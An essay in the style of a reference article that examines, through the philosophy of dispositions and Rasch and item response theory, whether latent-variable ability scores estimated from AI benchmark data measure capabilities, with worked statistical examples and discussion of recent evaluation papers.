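# Whether latent-variable scores estimated from performance data can count as dispositional measurements of AI systems

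## What a disposition is and what a latent-variable score is

Researchers and companies compare AI systems by recording their correct answers on benchmarks, which are usually fixed sets of questions. Latent-variable models are statistical models that summarize the results of many systems on many benchmarks. They introduce an unobserved quantity, the latent variable, to account for the pattern in the results, and estimate its value for each system. Factor analysis does this from the correlations between test results. Item response theory (IRT) models individual questions, using the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty to calculate the chance of a correct answer. Both methods come from the testing of people, where the estimated value is often called "ability", and AI researchers have kept the name.

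Suppose a language model takes tests in mathematics, coding and law alongside a few hundred other models, and receives an ability score of 1.2. That score could simply summarize the results, recording that this model did better than most, or it could describe a property of the model, namely how it would do on problems nobody has yet given it. Most people who read such scores want to know about the property, because decisions to buy or regulate a system depend on how it would handle new problems. Philosophers call properties of this kind dispositions. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that capabilities are dispositions and that latent-variable scores, as AI researchers usually produce them, do not measure them. Judging that claim requires knowing what a disposition is and how a score like 1.2 is produced.

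### Fragility and its parts

The standard example of a disposition is the fragility of a glass, which concerns what the glass would do if something hit it. A glass that is never hit is still fragile. Fragility has a triggering condition (a blow) and a manifestation (breaking), and it comes in degrees, because some glasses break under a lighter blow than others. It also has a causal basis, which consists of the properties of the glass, such as the way its molecules bond, that together with the blow cause it to break. Voudouris and colleagues count a causal basis and degrees among the minimal commitments of any serious account of dispositions. They add that it must make sense to compare two things even if nobody has tested them under identical conditions.

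Everyday disposition words like "fragile" don't fully specify the trigger or the manifestation. It is unclear whether a glass is fragile if it survives knocks but cracks when twisted, or whether a house of cards is fragile even though it collapses and does not shatter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) therefore separates such words from descriptions that name both the trigger and the manifestation, such as "disposed to break in response to a blow". "Mathematical ability" is like "fragile" in this respect, and is probably even less specific. Anyone who wants to measure it must first decide which problems, presented in which way, serve as the trigger.

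A further difficulty is that dispositions come in degrees. "It would break if something hit it" is either true or false of a glass, and cannot be truer of one glass than of another. The philosophers Manley and Wasserman, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, define degrees by counting cases, so that one glass is more disposed to break than another if it would break in a larger share of the possible situations in which something hits it. A benchmark percentage resembles such a share, so the encyclopedia's objection to the proposal applies to it too. There are infinitely many possible situations and some should weigh more than others, so the share means little until someone fixes the weights. In a benchmark, the weights depend on which questions its makers happened to collect. Voudouris and colleagues instead measure the degree on the scale of the trigger. For a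 glass that is the force at which it breaks, and for a model doing arithmetic it could be the largest number of steps at which it still mostly succeeds.

### Why "it would break if something hit it" is not enough

The simplest analysis of a disposition equates it with a conditional. A thing is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if it were struck. A glass in thick packing is a counterexample. It still seems fragile, but it would survive a blow because the packing stops the process by which the blow would break it. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition.

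Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, discusses a stranger kind of case, due to C. B. Martin, in which the trigger itself removes the disposition. In his example, a sorcerer plans to cast a spell that toughens a fragile glass the moment anything strikes it. Until then he leaves the glass unchanged, so it is as fragile as its exact duplicates from the same production line, yet it would not break if struck. Lewis calls such a disposition finkish. A trigger can also create a disposition, as when a device senses that a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live. The wire would then conduct if touched, although it is not now disposed to. A fast circuit-breaker is roughly a real example of the first kind of case, because it makes a live wire dead when a conductor touches it.

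Some philosophers defend the simple analysis by redescribing the examples. Choi and Gundersen say that the packed glass has lost its disposition to break when struck, and has only a disposition to break when struck without packing. Lewis replies, for the sorcerer's glass, that two things exactly alike in themselves and subject to the same laws of nature must have the same dispositions, and the glass's unprotected twin is certainly fragile. His repaired analysis, slightly simplified, says that a thing has the disposition if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if the trigger occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, the trigger and B would together cause the manifestation. This analysis correctly counts the sorcerer's glass as fragile, but it fails for the packed glass, which keeps its molecular structure when struck and still survives. Lewis leans towards handling that case by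 writing "without packing" into the trigger, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is hard to reconcile with his claim that exact duplicates share their dispositions.

Masking is common in AI. A company may wrap a model in filters that block harmful text, which Voudouris and colleagues compare to putting a fragile glass in a protective box. The model keeps its disposition to produce such text, but the system being tested is now the model and its filters together. A test result is hard to interpret unless the tester has said whether it describes the model alone or the combined system.

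### Does a disposition need a causal basis?

Lewis's repair includes a causal basis in the definition of a disposition, which an older tradition left out. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) asks how we would settle whether a man gave up a well-paid post for a humble government job out of patriotism or to escape military service. We would look at whether his words and actions, on this and other occasions, fit one trait or the other, and would not worry much about his inner pangs. On Ryle's account, saying that someone is in a cynical mood explains what he is doing and also lets us predict what he will do, or infer what he would have done, in given circumstances. Ryle compares it to saying that a glass was brittle enough to crack when a pebble struck it. The statement lets us draw inferences about behaviour, but does not report a hidden state behind it.

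Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, hold that every disposition has a causal basis. Their argument starts from a world in which earlier conditions determine everything that happens. When a glass is knocked in such a world, those conditions settle whether it breaks. If it does not break, it was not fragile. If it does, some condition was causally sufficient for the breaking, and that condition includes the basis. Where a disposition only makes its manifestation likely, the basis need only suffice for the right chance of that manifestation. The probabilistic case matters for language models because they commonly pick their words partly at random.

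Prior and her allies also hold that a disposition is distinct from its basis. One object is fragile because its atoms sit irregularly, another because the bonds between its molecules are weak, and fragility cannot be identical with both. They therefore take fragility to be the property of having some suitable basis. If they are right, two language models could share a capability through very different internal arrangements, and a failure to find a common mechanism would not show that a score measures nothing.

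McKitrick (2003), in *The bare metaphysical possibility of bare dispositions*, examines these arguments and finds no reason to deny that a disposition could be bare, that is, could lack any causal basis distinct from itself. The usual candidates are the charge and spin of fundamental particles, which seem to have no parts whose properties could explain what the particles do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument from determinism allows for bare dispositions, since the sufficient condition might include nothing more than the disposition itself. Even if particles have bare dispositions, a language model's output is produced by its architecture and parameters together with the input, so there is some causal basis for whatever dispositions the model has. It remains an open question whether a particular latent-variable score has anything to do with that basis.

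The choice of theory affects what counts as a measurement. Suppose that the score of 1.2 correctly predicts how the imaginary model does on a new test of medical knowledge, but only because companies that train heavily on code also tend to buy medical textbooks. A follower of Ryle could mostly accept the score, because a disposition statement only has to license correct inferences about what the model would do, and the score does this, provided the inferences also hold in circumstances that nobody has tried. A follower of Prior and colleagues would treat the correct prediction only as evidence about what produces the model's answers, and in this case the evidence is misleading. The score reflects whatever in the model produces right answers about code and the other tested subjects, while the medical answers come from something else that happens to accompany it. That connection will break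 as soon as a company trains heavily on code without buying the textbooks.

The finkish cases count against Ryle's view, at least in its plainest form. On that view, to call the sorcerer's glass fragile is only to license the inference that it would break. That inference is wrong, yet the glass is fragile. Ryle could reply that the word licenses only an inference about what fragile things usually do, and Lewis grants that the simple conditional holds as a rough generalisation. Even so, most of the later argument about AI scores takes the causal side, including that of Voudouris and colleagues. They require evidence that features of the situation make a difference to the behaviour, but not knowledge of the mechanism inside the model. A tester can get this evidence by holding the system fixed and varying those features.

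### Capability, propensity and performance

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to language models, with "trying" in place of the blow. Roughly, a model is capable of a task if it would reliably succeed when "trying" to do it. More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions, such as a way of phrasing the prompt and sampling the output, under which this conditional holds reliably across questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task, then the output succeeds. They use "trying" for convenience and take no stand on whether models have intentions.

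They propose a behavioural test for whether a model is trying in this thin sense. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, but not when the evaluator changes only the wording. For example, a model told to answer 57 to every question will be right when asked for the sum of 23 and 34. But it would presumably still answer 57 if 23 were changed to 24, which would show that it wasn't adding. The evaluator discards outputs that fail the test, even correct ones, and checks whether the model succeeds reliably on the rest.

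Each half of the definition addresses a way results can mislead. Because the definition requires only *some* set of background conditions, a failure under a clumsy prompt does not show that the capability is missing, just as a glass that survives a fall because it was packed may still be fragile. The requirement that the model try excludes success by coincidence. As an example, Harding and Sharadin cite work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its results fell when the researchers wrote examples on which those rules gave the wrong answer.

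The behavioural test has limits that its inventors concede. For a task like translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no harmless rewording to try. Behaviour alone may also fit two explanations, and then someone has to look inside the model to choose between them. The account is also more useful for determining whether a model has a capability than how much of it the model has.

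The definitions in Voudouris and colleagues are more useful for describing degrees. A capability is a disposition to succeed at tasks, seen in how success changes as the tasks demand more, for instance as a sum gets more digits. A propensity is a disposition to behave in a certain way, seen in how behaviour changes with incentives and situation, such as whether the user seems desperate or whether someone appears to be watching. Performance is what the system did when tested. Both kinds of disposition have a response function, a curve or surface that gives the probability of the behaviour in each set of circumstances, and performance provides some points from which to estimate it. A model that never explains how to build a bomb may lack the capability or only the propensity, and inability and refusal can look the same in a table of results.

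### The latent variable

The simplest latent-variable model contains one latent variable and a straight-line relation. For each test i,

X_i = λ_i η + e_i

Here X_i is a system's result on test i, and η (eta) is the system's value on the latent variable. The loading λ_i (lambda) measures how strongly the two are related, and e_i is the remainder, which comes from luck and whatever is specific to that test. Statisticians usually rescale the results and η so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the systems. A system with η = 1.2 is therefore 1.2 standard deviations above the average.

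The model assumes local independence, which means that among systems with the same η, a system's result on one test doesn't help predict its result on another. If mathematics and coding results were still correlated among systems with the same η, something besides η would be linking them and the model would be wrong. Given local independence, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.8 for mathematics, 0.7 for coding and 0.6 for law, the correlations are 0.56 for mathematics and coding, 0.48 for mathematics and law, and 0.42 for coding and law.

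Data from three tests can hardly contradict the model, because one can usually find three loadings that fit three positive correlations. With four tests, real data can contradict it, because only four loadings must fit six correlations. The model then requires, for example, that the correlation between tests 1 and 2 multiplied by that between tests 3 and 4 equal the correlation between tests 1 and 3 multiplied by that between tests 2 and 4.

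Principal component analysis often stands in for factor analysis, and its output looks much the same, but it makes no such claim. It forms a weighted sum of the results,

C = w_1 X_1 + w_2 X_2 + w_3 X_3

and chooses the weights, whose squares must add up to 1, so that C varies as much as possible across systems. There is no η in it and no assumption about what links the tests. Every table of results has a first principal component, much as every table has an average. For the three imaginary tests the first component takes up about 66 per cent of the total variance, where the factor accounts for about 50 per cent. The component does better only because it absorbs some of what is peculiar to each test, whereas the factor has to account for what the tests share.

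### The variable and the score

We can't observe η directly, so the ability of 1.2 is an estimate of it calculated from the test results. The two are easy to confuse because both are called "ability". With the loadings above, and the usual assumption that every variable follows a bell curve, the best estimate is about 0.52 times the mathematics result plus 0.32 times the coding result plus 0.22 times the law result. The imaginary model scored 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0 standard deviations above average on the three tests, which gives 1.2. A second model that scored 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0, and so is much weaker in mathematics and stronger in law, also gets 1.2. The estimate is also imprecise. With only three tests, its standard error is nearly half a unit, so the first model's η could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.1.

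So the score is a weighted sum of results, like a principal component, and anyone can calculate it whether or not η corresponds to anything in the systems. More tests would shrink the standard error but wouldn't settle whether η does. The equation also has no term for the circumstances, which correspond to the blow in the case of the glass. It includes only the label i, which identifies the test but not what made it hard.

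There are three main views of what a latent-variable score is. On the causal view, the latent variable η stands for something in the systems that causes their results, and the score measures that cause with some error. On the descriptive view, η only summarizes the correlations among results, and the score summarizes how one system did. On the third view, the score measures a disposition only if further conditions hold, for example that someone has rated the demands of the tasks without looking at which systems pass them.

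## The Rasch model and the argument that its scores are not measurements of dispositions

Voudouris and colleagues' argument against latent-variable scores has three premises. The first is that capabilities and propensities are dispositions. The second is that to measure a disposition, an investigator must hypothesise which circumstances affect the behaviour, measure those circumstances without relying on how the system behaves, and then vary them to find out how the chance of the behaviour changes. The third is that data-driven item response theory, which estimates abilities and difficulties together using only a table of passes and failures, includes none of these steps. If all three premises are true, an ability score from such a model does not measure a capability, however well the model fits the table.

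Voudouris and colleagues write the response function of a disposition as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v, such as a correct answer, given π and θ. Here π stands for the circumstances, and θ for whatever properties of the system combine with them to produce the behaviour. For the fragility of a glass, π is mainly the force of the blow. For a cyberattack, they suggest that π might include the complexity of the chain of exploits, the novelty of the vulnerability and the specialist knowledge required. They admit that nobody yet knows which features of a mathematics problem make it hard for a language model, and they regard finding out as the central task of the field.

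Their example of a number produced without these steps is a temperature for a cup of tea, reported by people with no theory of heat. These people would dip eight indicators into the tea: a piece of chocolate, two people's hands and some glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with a single mark. They would note whether the chocolate melts, whether each person flinches and whether each liquid passes its mark. If five of the eight indicators respond, they report a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to get a higher number, but a different set of tubes would give a different number for the same tea, and they would have no basis for extending the scale beyond the temperatures they tried. Voudouris and colleagues think a score of 62.5% on a competition mathematics benchmark is no better as a measurement.

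The fault in the example is that the tea dippers don't know what their indicators respond to, or at what level, not that they count yes-or-no results. In *Causal Rasch models*, Stenner, Fisher and colleagues (2013) describe a real thermometer, the NexTemp, with small cavities that change from green to black. Its user reads the temperature from the number that have changed. That count is a measurement because the temperature each cavity indicates is fixed by a theory of how the cavities work rather than by a table of past readings.

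Voudouris and colleagues accept that item response theory can be used with prior knowledge of what makes a task difficult, and say that its limitations are "not inherent to IRT as such". In their example from memory research, people must remember a list while dealing with distracting items. Theory predicts that the task is harder when the distractors are the list items in a different order than when they are in the same order. The psychologist therefore knows before anyone takes the test which version should be harder, and why, and needs the statistical model only to estimate how much harder. They object to studies of AI that estimate difficulty from the results alone. Three of them co-wrote one of the studies they cite as examples.

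### The model

The simplest item response model is named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It gives the probability that system j passes item i as

P(j passes i) = e^(θ_j − b_i) / (1 + e^(θ_j − b_i))

where θ_j is the system's ability and b_i is the item's difficulty. (This θ is a single number, whereas in p(v | π, θ) the same letter covers every property of the system that matters.) Only the difference between ability and difficulty counts. When they are equal, the system has a 50 per cent chance of passing. When ability is higher by 1 the chance is 73 per cent, and when it is lower by 1 the chance is 27 per cent.

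In data-driven use, a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed table. For 100 systems and 1,000 questions, it summarizes 100,000 results with 1,099 independent numbers. The number is not 1,100 because the probabilities depend only on the differences between abilities and difficulties. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty doesn't change those differences, so someone has to choose the zero point.

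The Rasch model is attractive because it is meant to show whether a benchmark result of 80 per cent reflects a strong system or an easy benchmark. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) says a key benefit of item response theory is that it "separates benchmark difficulty from model capability". Voudouris and colleagues object that the model does not justify calling its parameters "capability" and "difficulty". On their view, a high b_i indicates only that many systems failed the item, and a low θ_j only that the system failed items that others tended to pass.

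### Difficulty estimated from failures

Their most general objection is that explaining failures by such difficulties is circular. If an evaluator attributes a system's failure to a question's high b, and b is high only because systems failed the question, the evaluator has explained nothing. A simple partial remedy is to estimate b from other systems before giving the question to the new one, so that the new system's failures don't affect the difficulty used to judge it. But b still depends on the other systems' failures, so the remedy works only if the difficulty estimated from those systems also holds for the new one.

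Rasch considered this circularity in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (1961), where he compares his approach to the way classical mechanics introduced mass and force as measurable quantities. Suppose an experimenter pulls several carts with several springs, each stretched to its own fixed length, and records only the accelerations. Acceleration equals force divided by mass, so the experimenter can work out the relative forces and relative masses together from one table, much as a computer works out difficulties and abilities. The experiment can also test the assumption behind this calculation, because if one spring accelerates a light cart twice as much as another spring does, it must also accelerate a heavy cart twice as much. The Rasch model makes a similar claim about pairs of items, so a table of results can contradict it.

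The comparison with physics is a good answer to the objection that quantities estimated together must be meaningless. However, physicists can also work out a spring's force from how far it is stretched, and can then predict what it will do to a cart before attaching it. An evaluator whose only estimate of a task's difficulty comes from the performance data has no independent measurement like the spring's stretch.

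Without it, two items can have the same difficulty for unrelated reasons. A long multiplication and a question about an obscure treaty might both have b = 1. Someone who only wants to predict results can ignore the difference as long as each system has the same chance of success on both. But suppose a developer trains its next model on far more arithmetic, and the multiplication becomes easy for that model while the treaty question doesn't. The evaluator could not have foreseen this from the two equal b values.

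Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, studied what question difficulties reflect when they are estimated from models' answers. They used a close relative of the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of each question in MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from the answers of 1,000 open-weight models. They then tried to predict these difficulties from nine features of the wording, including how long a chain of reasoning a question seemed to need and how many names it contained. The nine features explained less than 4 per cent of the variation. A high density of names was associated with greater difficulty in science and mathematics questions, but not with difficulty in other subjects. Even predictions from a small language model's encoding of the whole question and its answer options explained only about 13 per cent.

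So the methods Paquin and Jain tried couldn't recover most of what makes an MMLU question hard for these models from its text. Some of that difficulty presumably depends on whether the models met the relevant fact in training, but b doesn't identify the cause. Paquin and Jain also estimated one ability from science and mathematics questions and another from the rest, however, and the two correlated at 0.965 across models. Questions that are hard for different reasons may therefore still rank most of today's models in nearly the same order.

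Voudouris and colleagues also complain that difficulties estimated from data don't show how to write new items of a chosen difficulty. Someone who wants a question with b = 1.5 has to write many questions, try them on many systems and keep those that come out near 1.5. A theory of what makes items difficult allows a quicker method. Stenner and colleagues report an example from the Knox cube test of short-term memory. A Rasch analysis had shown a one-unit gap in the scale where there were no items. A researcher used an equation that predicts difficulty from an item's features to build an item for the gap, and later data confirmed that it fell there.

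Adding the theory did not change the Rasch formula. Stenner and colleagues therefore distinguish a descriptive Rasch model, which summarizes a table, from a causal one, which also correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes. Their main example is a reading scale that gives readers and texts values in the same unit. If a pupil's reading ability rises by 100 units and the teacher assigns a text that is 100 units more complex, the pupil should answer the same share of questions correctly. This should hold for weak and strong readers alike. They call a Rasch analysis without such a theory "a black box" and warn that a good fit to the data is no substitute for trying the intervention. This supports the concession in Voudouris and colleagues, because the two kinds of model share the same mathematics and differ in where the item difficulties come from and what the investigators have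 tried.

Because difficulty is estimated from failures, the scale also cannot extend to items that no system has passed. If every system fails an item, raising its difficulty, b, always improves the fit, so b has no finite best estimate. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study of 192 language models. They removed questions that had no answers or on which all the models had the same result, which left 5,067 of 5,255. Items too dangerous to give to any system also have no estimated difficulty, though these are the tasks for which regulators most want forecasts.

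Voudouris and colleagues go further and say that people must be able to solve and verify the tasks. That is too strong, as one of them, Hernández-Orallo, has since said. He points out in *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) that people can set and check questions they cannot solve. For example, finding the rule behind a sequence can be very hard, but checking a proposed rule is easy. He keeps the narrower objection that item response theory cannot predict how difficult an item is before anyone has solved it.

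His alternative starts from the answer, which is a rule such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The examinee sees the first few countries and has to continue the list. To estimate the difficulty, he uses a reference language model to calculate how improbable the rule's wording is given those first countries. He then adds the logarithm of the number of steps the reference model takes to carry out the rule. The calculation doesn't use any examinee's results. Twelve language models did worse on items with higher estimates, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The method covers only problems with a hidden rule, and the estimates depend on the choice of reference model, but it shows that an evaluator can make a useful estimate of an item's difficulty before anyone attempts it.

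### Does a score depend on the other systems in the table?

The most serious objection from Voudouris and colleagues is that ability and difficulty estimates shift when researchers add stronger systems to the comparison group or remove weaker ones. A system's capability doesn't change when another company releases a model, so an estimate that does change in that case cannot be a measurement of it. They call it a "trivial requirement" that the measurement of one system be independent of the measurement of another.

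This objection is surprising when made to Rasch in particular. Rasch opens his 1961 paper with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's complaint that psychometric methods deal with groups when psychologists ought to study individuals, and he offers his models as an attempt at an answer. He then sets out four requirements for a proper comparison. A comparison of two items must not depend on which people took them or which other items were compared, and a comparison of two people must not depend on which items they took or which other people took part. The last requirement is almost the same as the one Voudouris and colleagues say data-driven models violate. Meeting these requirements is usually called specific objectivity, which *Dichotomous Rasch Model derived from Specific Objectivity* describes as "sample-free" item difficulties and "test-free" person measures.

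It takes only a few lines to see how the model achieves this. Take one system of ability θ and two items with difficulties b1 and b2. Write D1 for 1 + e^(θ − b1), the denominator in the formula for item 1, and D2 for the one in the formula for item 2. The chance of failing an item is 1 divided by its denominator. If the results on the two items are independent for a given ability, as the model assumes, then

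P(passes only item 1) = e^(θ − b1) / (D1 × D2)

P(passes only item 2) = e^(θ − b2) / (D1 × D2)

Now look only at cases in which the system passed exactly one of the two. The chance that it was item 1 is the upper expression divided by the sum of both. The denominators cancel, and so does the factor e^θ that both numerators contain, which leaves

P(it was item 1) = e^(−b1) / (e^(−b1) + e^(−b2))

In the Rasch model, when a system passes exactly one of two items, the chance that it passed item 1 does not depend on its ability, θ. With item difficulties b1 = 0 and b2 = 1, that chance is 0.73 for every system, even though pass rates vary with ability. A system with θ = 0 passes item 1 half the time and item 2 about 27 per cent of the time, while one with θ = 3 passes them 95 and 88 per cent of the time. The gap between the two items' pass rates therefore shrinks from 23 percentage points to 7.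 The stronger system also passes exactly one item less often, in about 16 per cent of cases compared with 50.

An investigator can therefore estimate the gap in difficulty without knowing anyone's ability. If 1,000 systems each pass exactly one of the two items, 731 passing item 1 and 269 passing item 2, the estimate of b2 − b1 is the natural logarithm of 731/269, or about 1. Adding stronger systems changes the number of such results but, apart from chance, doesn't change the ratio. Rasch concluded that any assumption about populations is "superfluous" for comparing items or persons. If the model holds, the charge of population dependence is false for gaps in difficulty and, by the same reasoning with the roles of items and systems exchanged, for gaps in ability.

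But this depends on the Rasch model holding for all the systems in the table. Suppose that item 1 is an arithmetic question, item 2 is a question about contract law, and the 1,000 results came from models trained mostly on code. Suppose we add 1,000 results, again with exactly one pass each, from models trained mostly on legal documents, and that 269 of these passes are on item 1 and 731 on item 2. The combined table has 1,000 passes on each item, so the estimated gap is log 1, or zero. The items therefore appear equally hard, although within each group one is harder than the other. If the legal models supply only a quarter of the results, the estimate is about 0.47. An investigator could get any value between 1 and −1 by changing the mixture.

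The charge is correct in a case like this, and the problem affects ability scores as well as question difficulties. A coding model's ability score will depend on how many law questions the test contains, and calling all the questions measures of one ability hides the reason. So Voudouris and colleagues are wrong that every data-driven model must be population-dependent, but they may still be right about most actual tables of AI results.

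The evidence on fit is not encouraging for the strict Rasch model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested it on eight benchmarks that check whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. Voudouris is one of the paper's two senior authors. They compared the Rasch model with a version in which every item also has a discrimination a_i, a number for how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

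P(j passes i) = e^(a_i(θ_j − b_i)) / (1 + e^(a_i(θ_j − b_i)))

The Rasch model is the special case in which all items have the same discrimination. Statistical tests rejected that restriction on all eight benchmarks. Discriminations within each benchmark varied by a factor of about ten, so the tests weren't just detecting trivial differences, as they can with this many results.

When items differ in discrimination, ability no longer cancels out. With b1 = 0 and b2 = 1 as before, but a discrimination of 1 for item 1 and 2 for item 2, a system with θ = 0 that passes exactly one item has an 88 per cent chance of having passed item 1. For a system with θ = 3, the chance is 27 per cent. An investigator who fits the Rasch model to these items will therefore find item 1 easier than item 2 in a table of weak systems and harder in a table of strong ones. If the two-parameter model is true, it can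 describe both tables with one set of item values. But the usual ways of fitting it assume a distribution of abilities, which Rasch wanted to avoid. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assume a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as do Paquin and Jain. A score on such a scale is a distance from the average system in the table, so the scale's zero and unit depend on which systems are being compared.

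Some items fit even worse. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), which proposes short tests for ranking models, notes that weaker models score higher than stronger ones on some items. Because its statistical model uses a single discrimination for all items, it excludes those with a negative correlation between score and ability. This is sensible for a short test meant to reproduce a ranking, but it also means that the remaining items are consistent with one another partly because the method removed those that were not.

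Paquin and Jain divided their 1,000 models at random into two groups of 500, estimated every item's difficulty separately in each group, and found that the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992. This shows that 500 models are enough for precise estimates, but it doesn't answer the objection, because two random halves of one leaderboard contain nearly the same mixture of systems. If half the models in each group were coding models and half were legal models, both groups would give a difficulty gap of about zero for the two items above, and they would agree on a misleading number. A better test compares groups that differ in kind. Paquin and Jain also did this, using families of models with different architectures, and found differential item functioning, which means that some questions were easier for one family than for another even among models with the same overall ability. They treat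 this as a supplementary finding, and their main results do not establish that abilities are incomparable across models.

Even a true model can give poor estimates. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested four common estimation methods on artificial results generated from three item response models, with item values and ability distributions taken from six language model benchmarks. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item values when there were few systems or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. Real collections of AI systems often have both features. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models, for instance, cover only 50 combinations of model family and size, because many are variants of one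 another.

### What anchor items can repair

One kind of population dependence is harmless and easy to remove. Suppose three systems have abilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the software sets the average to zero, so that it reports −1, 0 and 1. Adding a fourth system with an ability of 5 on the original scale raises the average to 2, and the first three scores become −2, −1 and 0. The three systems seem to have lost ability, but the differences between them are the same. Rasch avoids this by permanently setting the difficulty of one reference item to zero. In practice, testers use several such items, called anchors, which can also put two different tests on one scale if both tests include them.

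Anchor items fix the zero of the scale, and in the two-parameter model a set of anchors with fixed values also fixes the unit, but anchors don't make the statistical model true. If the order of item difficulty differs between coding models and legal models, arithmetic anchors give the coding models an advantage, while law anchors favor the legal models.

The anchors must also keep their difficulty over time. Suppose the answer to an anchor with b = 0 leaks into training data, so that newer systems behave as if its difficulty were −2. A tester who relies on this item alone and still takes its difficulty to be 0 will overestimate every new system's ability by 2 units. If the tester uses ten anchors and only one has leaked, the tester would notice that its results don't fit those on the other nine. But if all ten have become easier by the same amount, the results look exactly as they would if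 the new systems were more able, and the tester would have to find out about the leak some other way.

Testers also cannot always check whether an item is fit to be an anchor. The standard check compares systems of equal ability from two groups to see whether the item is equally hard for both. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), which compares versions of the same benchmark in different languages, points out that this matching is ill-defined there because the language itself affects how well models do overall. The tester cannot choose anchors without comparable ability estimates, which themselves depend on anchors. To avoid this circularity, the tester would need an independent reason to think that an item makes the same demands on both groups.

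Rasch's own checks of his model also depend on someone suspecting how it might fail. For a test in which children read aloud, he sorted the children by their total number of misreadings and found that the average number in each text rose in proportion to the total. But he says an effective check requires grouping the data to expose a suspected departure from the model. Sorting AI systems by total score might never reveal the difference between coding and legal models, because the two kinds could have the same totals. To find it, someone has to suspect that training data matters and group the systems accordingly.

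### What the demand for causes amounts to

Voudouris and colleagues say that a disposition specifies a causal structure, but they don't require knowledge of the mechanism inside the system. In their own formula θ is latent, and an evaluator who follows their advice would still estimate it from the system's passes and failures. So the objection to data-driven scores cannot be that they estimate a latent variable, or that nobody knows what in the system the variable stands for.

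The difference lies in how the Rasch model treats the circumstances. The linear logistic test model replaces each b_i in the Rasch formula with a value calculated from measured features of the item, such as the number of steps in a sum, and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. The result is a special case of p(v | π, θ), with a latent ability and a measured π. In effect, then, Voudouris and colleagues require someone to measure the circumstances independently of the results.

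An ordinary benchmark already does part of what the argument requires, because one system answers every question and so stays fixed while the circumstances vary. But the benchmark doesn't record what varied from question to question, since each question's difficulty, b, is estimated only from the results.

Independent measurement isn't quite enough. An evaluator could count the digits in every multiplication before testing and find that success falls as the digits increase. But if the short problems came from a popular website and the long ones didn't, success might fall only because the model had seen more of the short problems' answers in training. To rule this out, the evaluator must vary the number of digits while keeping the source of the problems the same. Voudouris and colleagues include this requirement when they ask evaluators to control sampling and isolate each effect from irrelevant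 variation. Their second premise is therefore a causal demand after all, but it concerns how circumstances affect behaviour.

This is also easier with AI systems than with people. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that language models can cheaply rate an item's difficulty by applying a written rubric, and that one AI system can answer thousands of items, which few people could do. Psychologists needed large groups of test-takers partly because they had neither advantage.

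It is less clear that a measurement must begin with a hypothesis about the relevant circumstances. Voudouris and colleagues note that early work on thermometers made progress despite mistaken theories of heat. In the tea example, the dippers might try their eight indicators in a hundred cups and find that the indicators always respond in the same order, so that any cup that melts the chocolate also moves the liquid in the first three tubes. They would then have good reason to think that one property of the tea caused all eight responses, and they could rank the cups by it before anyone had a theory of what it was. The pattern would not prove this, however. If the hotter cups were also always the stronger ones, some indicators might be responding to heat and others to strength, and the dippers would need to make some weak hot tea to find out. Similarly, a data-driven model that fits well could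 be a reason to look for a single capability.

Other papers have cited the argument, and the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter whose contributors include two of the argument's authors, summarized it without criticism. No detailed published reply seems to have appeared by December 2026. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) comes closest to an opposing position. It proposes inferring "latent dispositions" of AI systems, such as suggestibility, from patterns of behaviour, and describes the outcome as "a measurement profile, not a metaphysical assertion". On this approach, calling a model suggestible implies no particular view of its internal workings. But it proposes examining behaviour across different prompts, contexts and demands, so it doesn't defend scores from a single fixed table.

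Someone who agrees with Ryle that a disposition statement only licenses inferences about behaviour can give a fuller reply. A Rasch score licenses such inferences. If a system has an ability of 1.2, we can infer that it has a 77 per cent chance of passing an item with difficulty 0 and a 31 per cent chance of passing one with difficulty 2. We can make the same kind of inference about items the system has never taken, provided that other systems have taken them. If these inferences are correct, the follower of Ryle can argue that a measurement of a disposition need do nothing more, and can dismiss the question of what causes the answers.

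The population problem already limits this reply, because the inferences fail for systems to which the estimated difficulties don't apply. The reply is also limited because the Rasch model describes circumstances only by their difficulty, which is estimated from which systems pass. When Ryle calls a glass brittle, the inference is about what happens if a pebble strikes it, and anyone can recognize a pebble striking a glass. Suppose an evaluator takes a multiplication from the benchmark and adds a digit to one of the numbers. The new problem has no estimated difficulty until other systems have tried it, so the score of 1.2 supports no inference about whether the system would solve it. Yet whether a system can solve a slightly longer multiplication is one of the simplest things one could want to know about its ability in arithmetic. A follower of Ryle can do without the cause, but still needs,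 as much as Voudouris and colleagues do, a description of the circumstances that doesn't depend on which systems pass.

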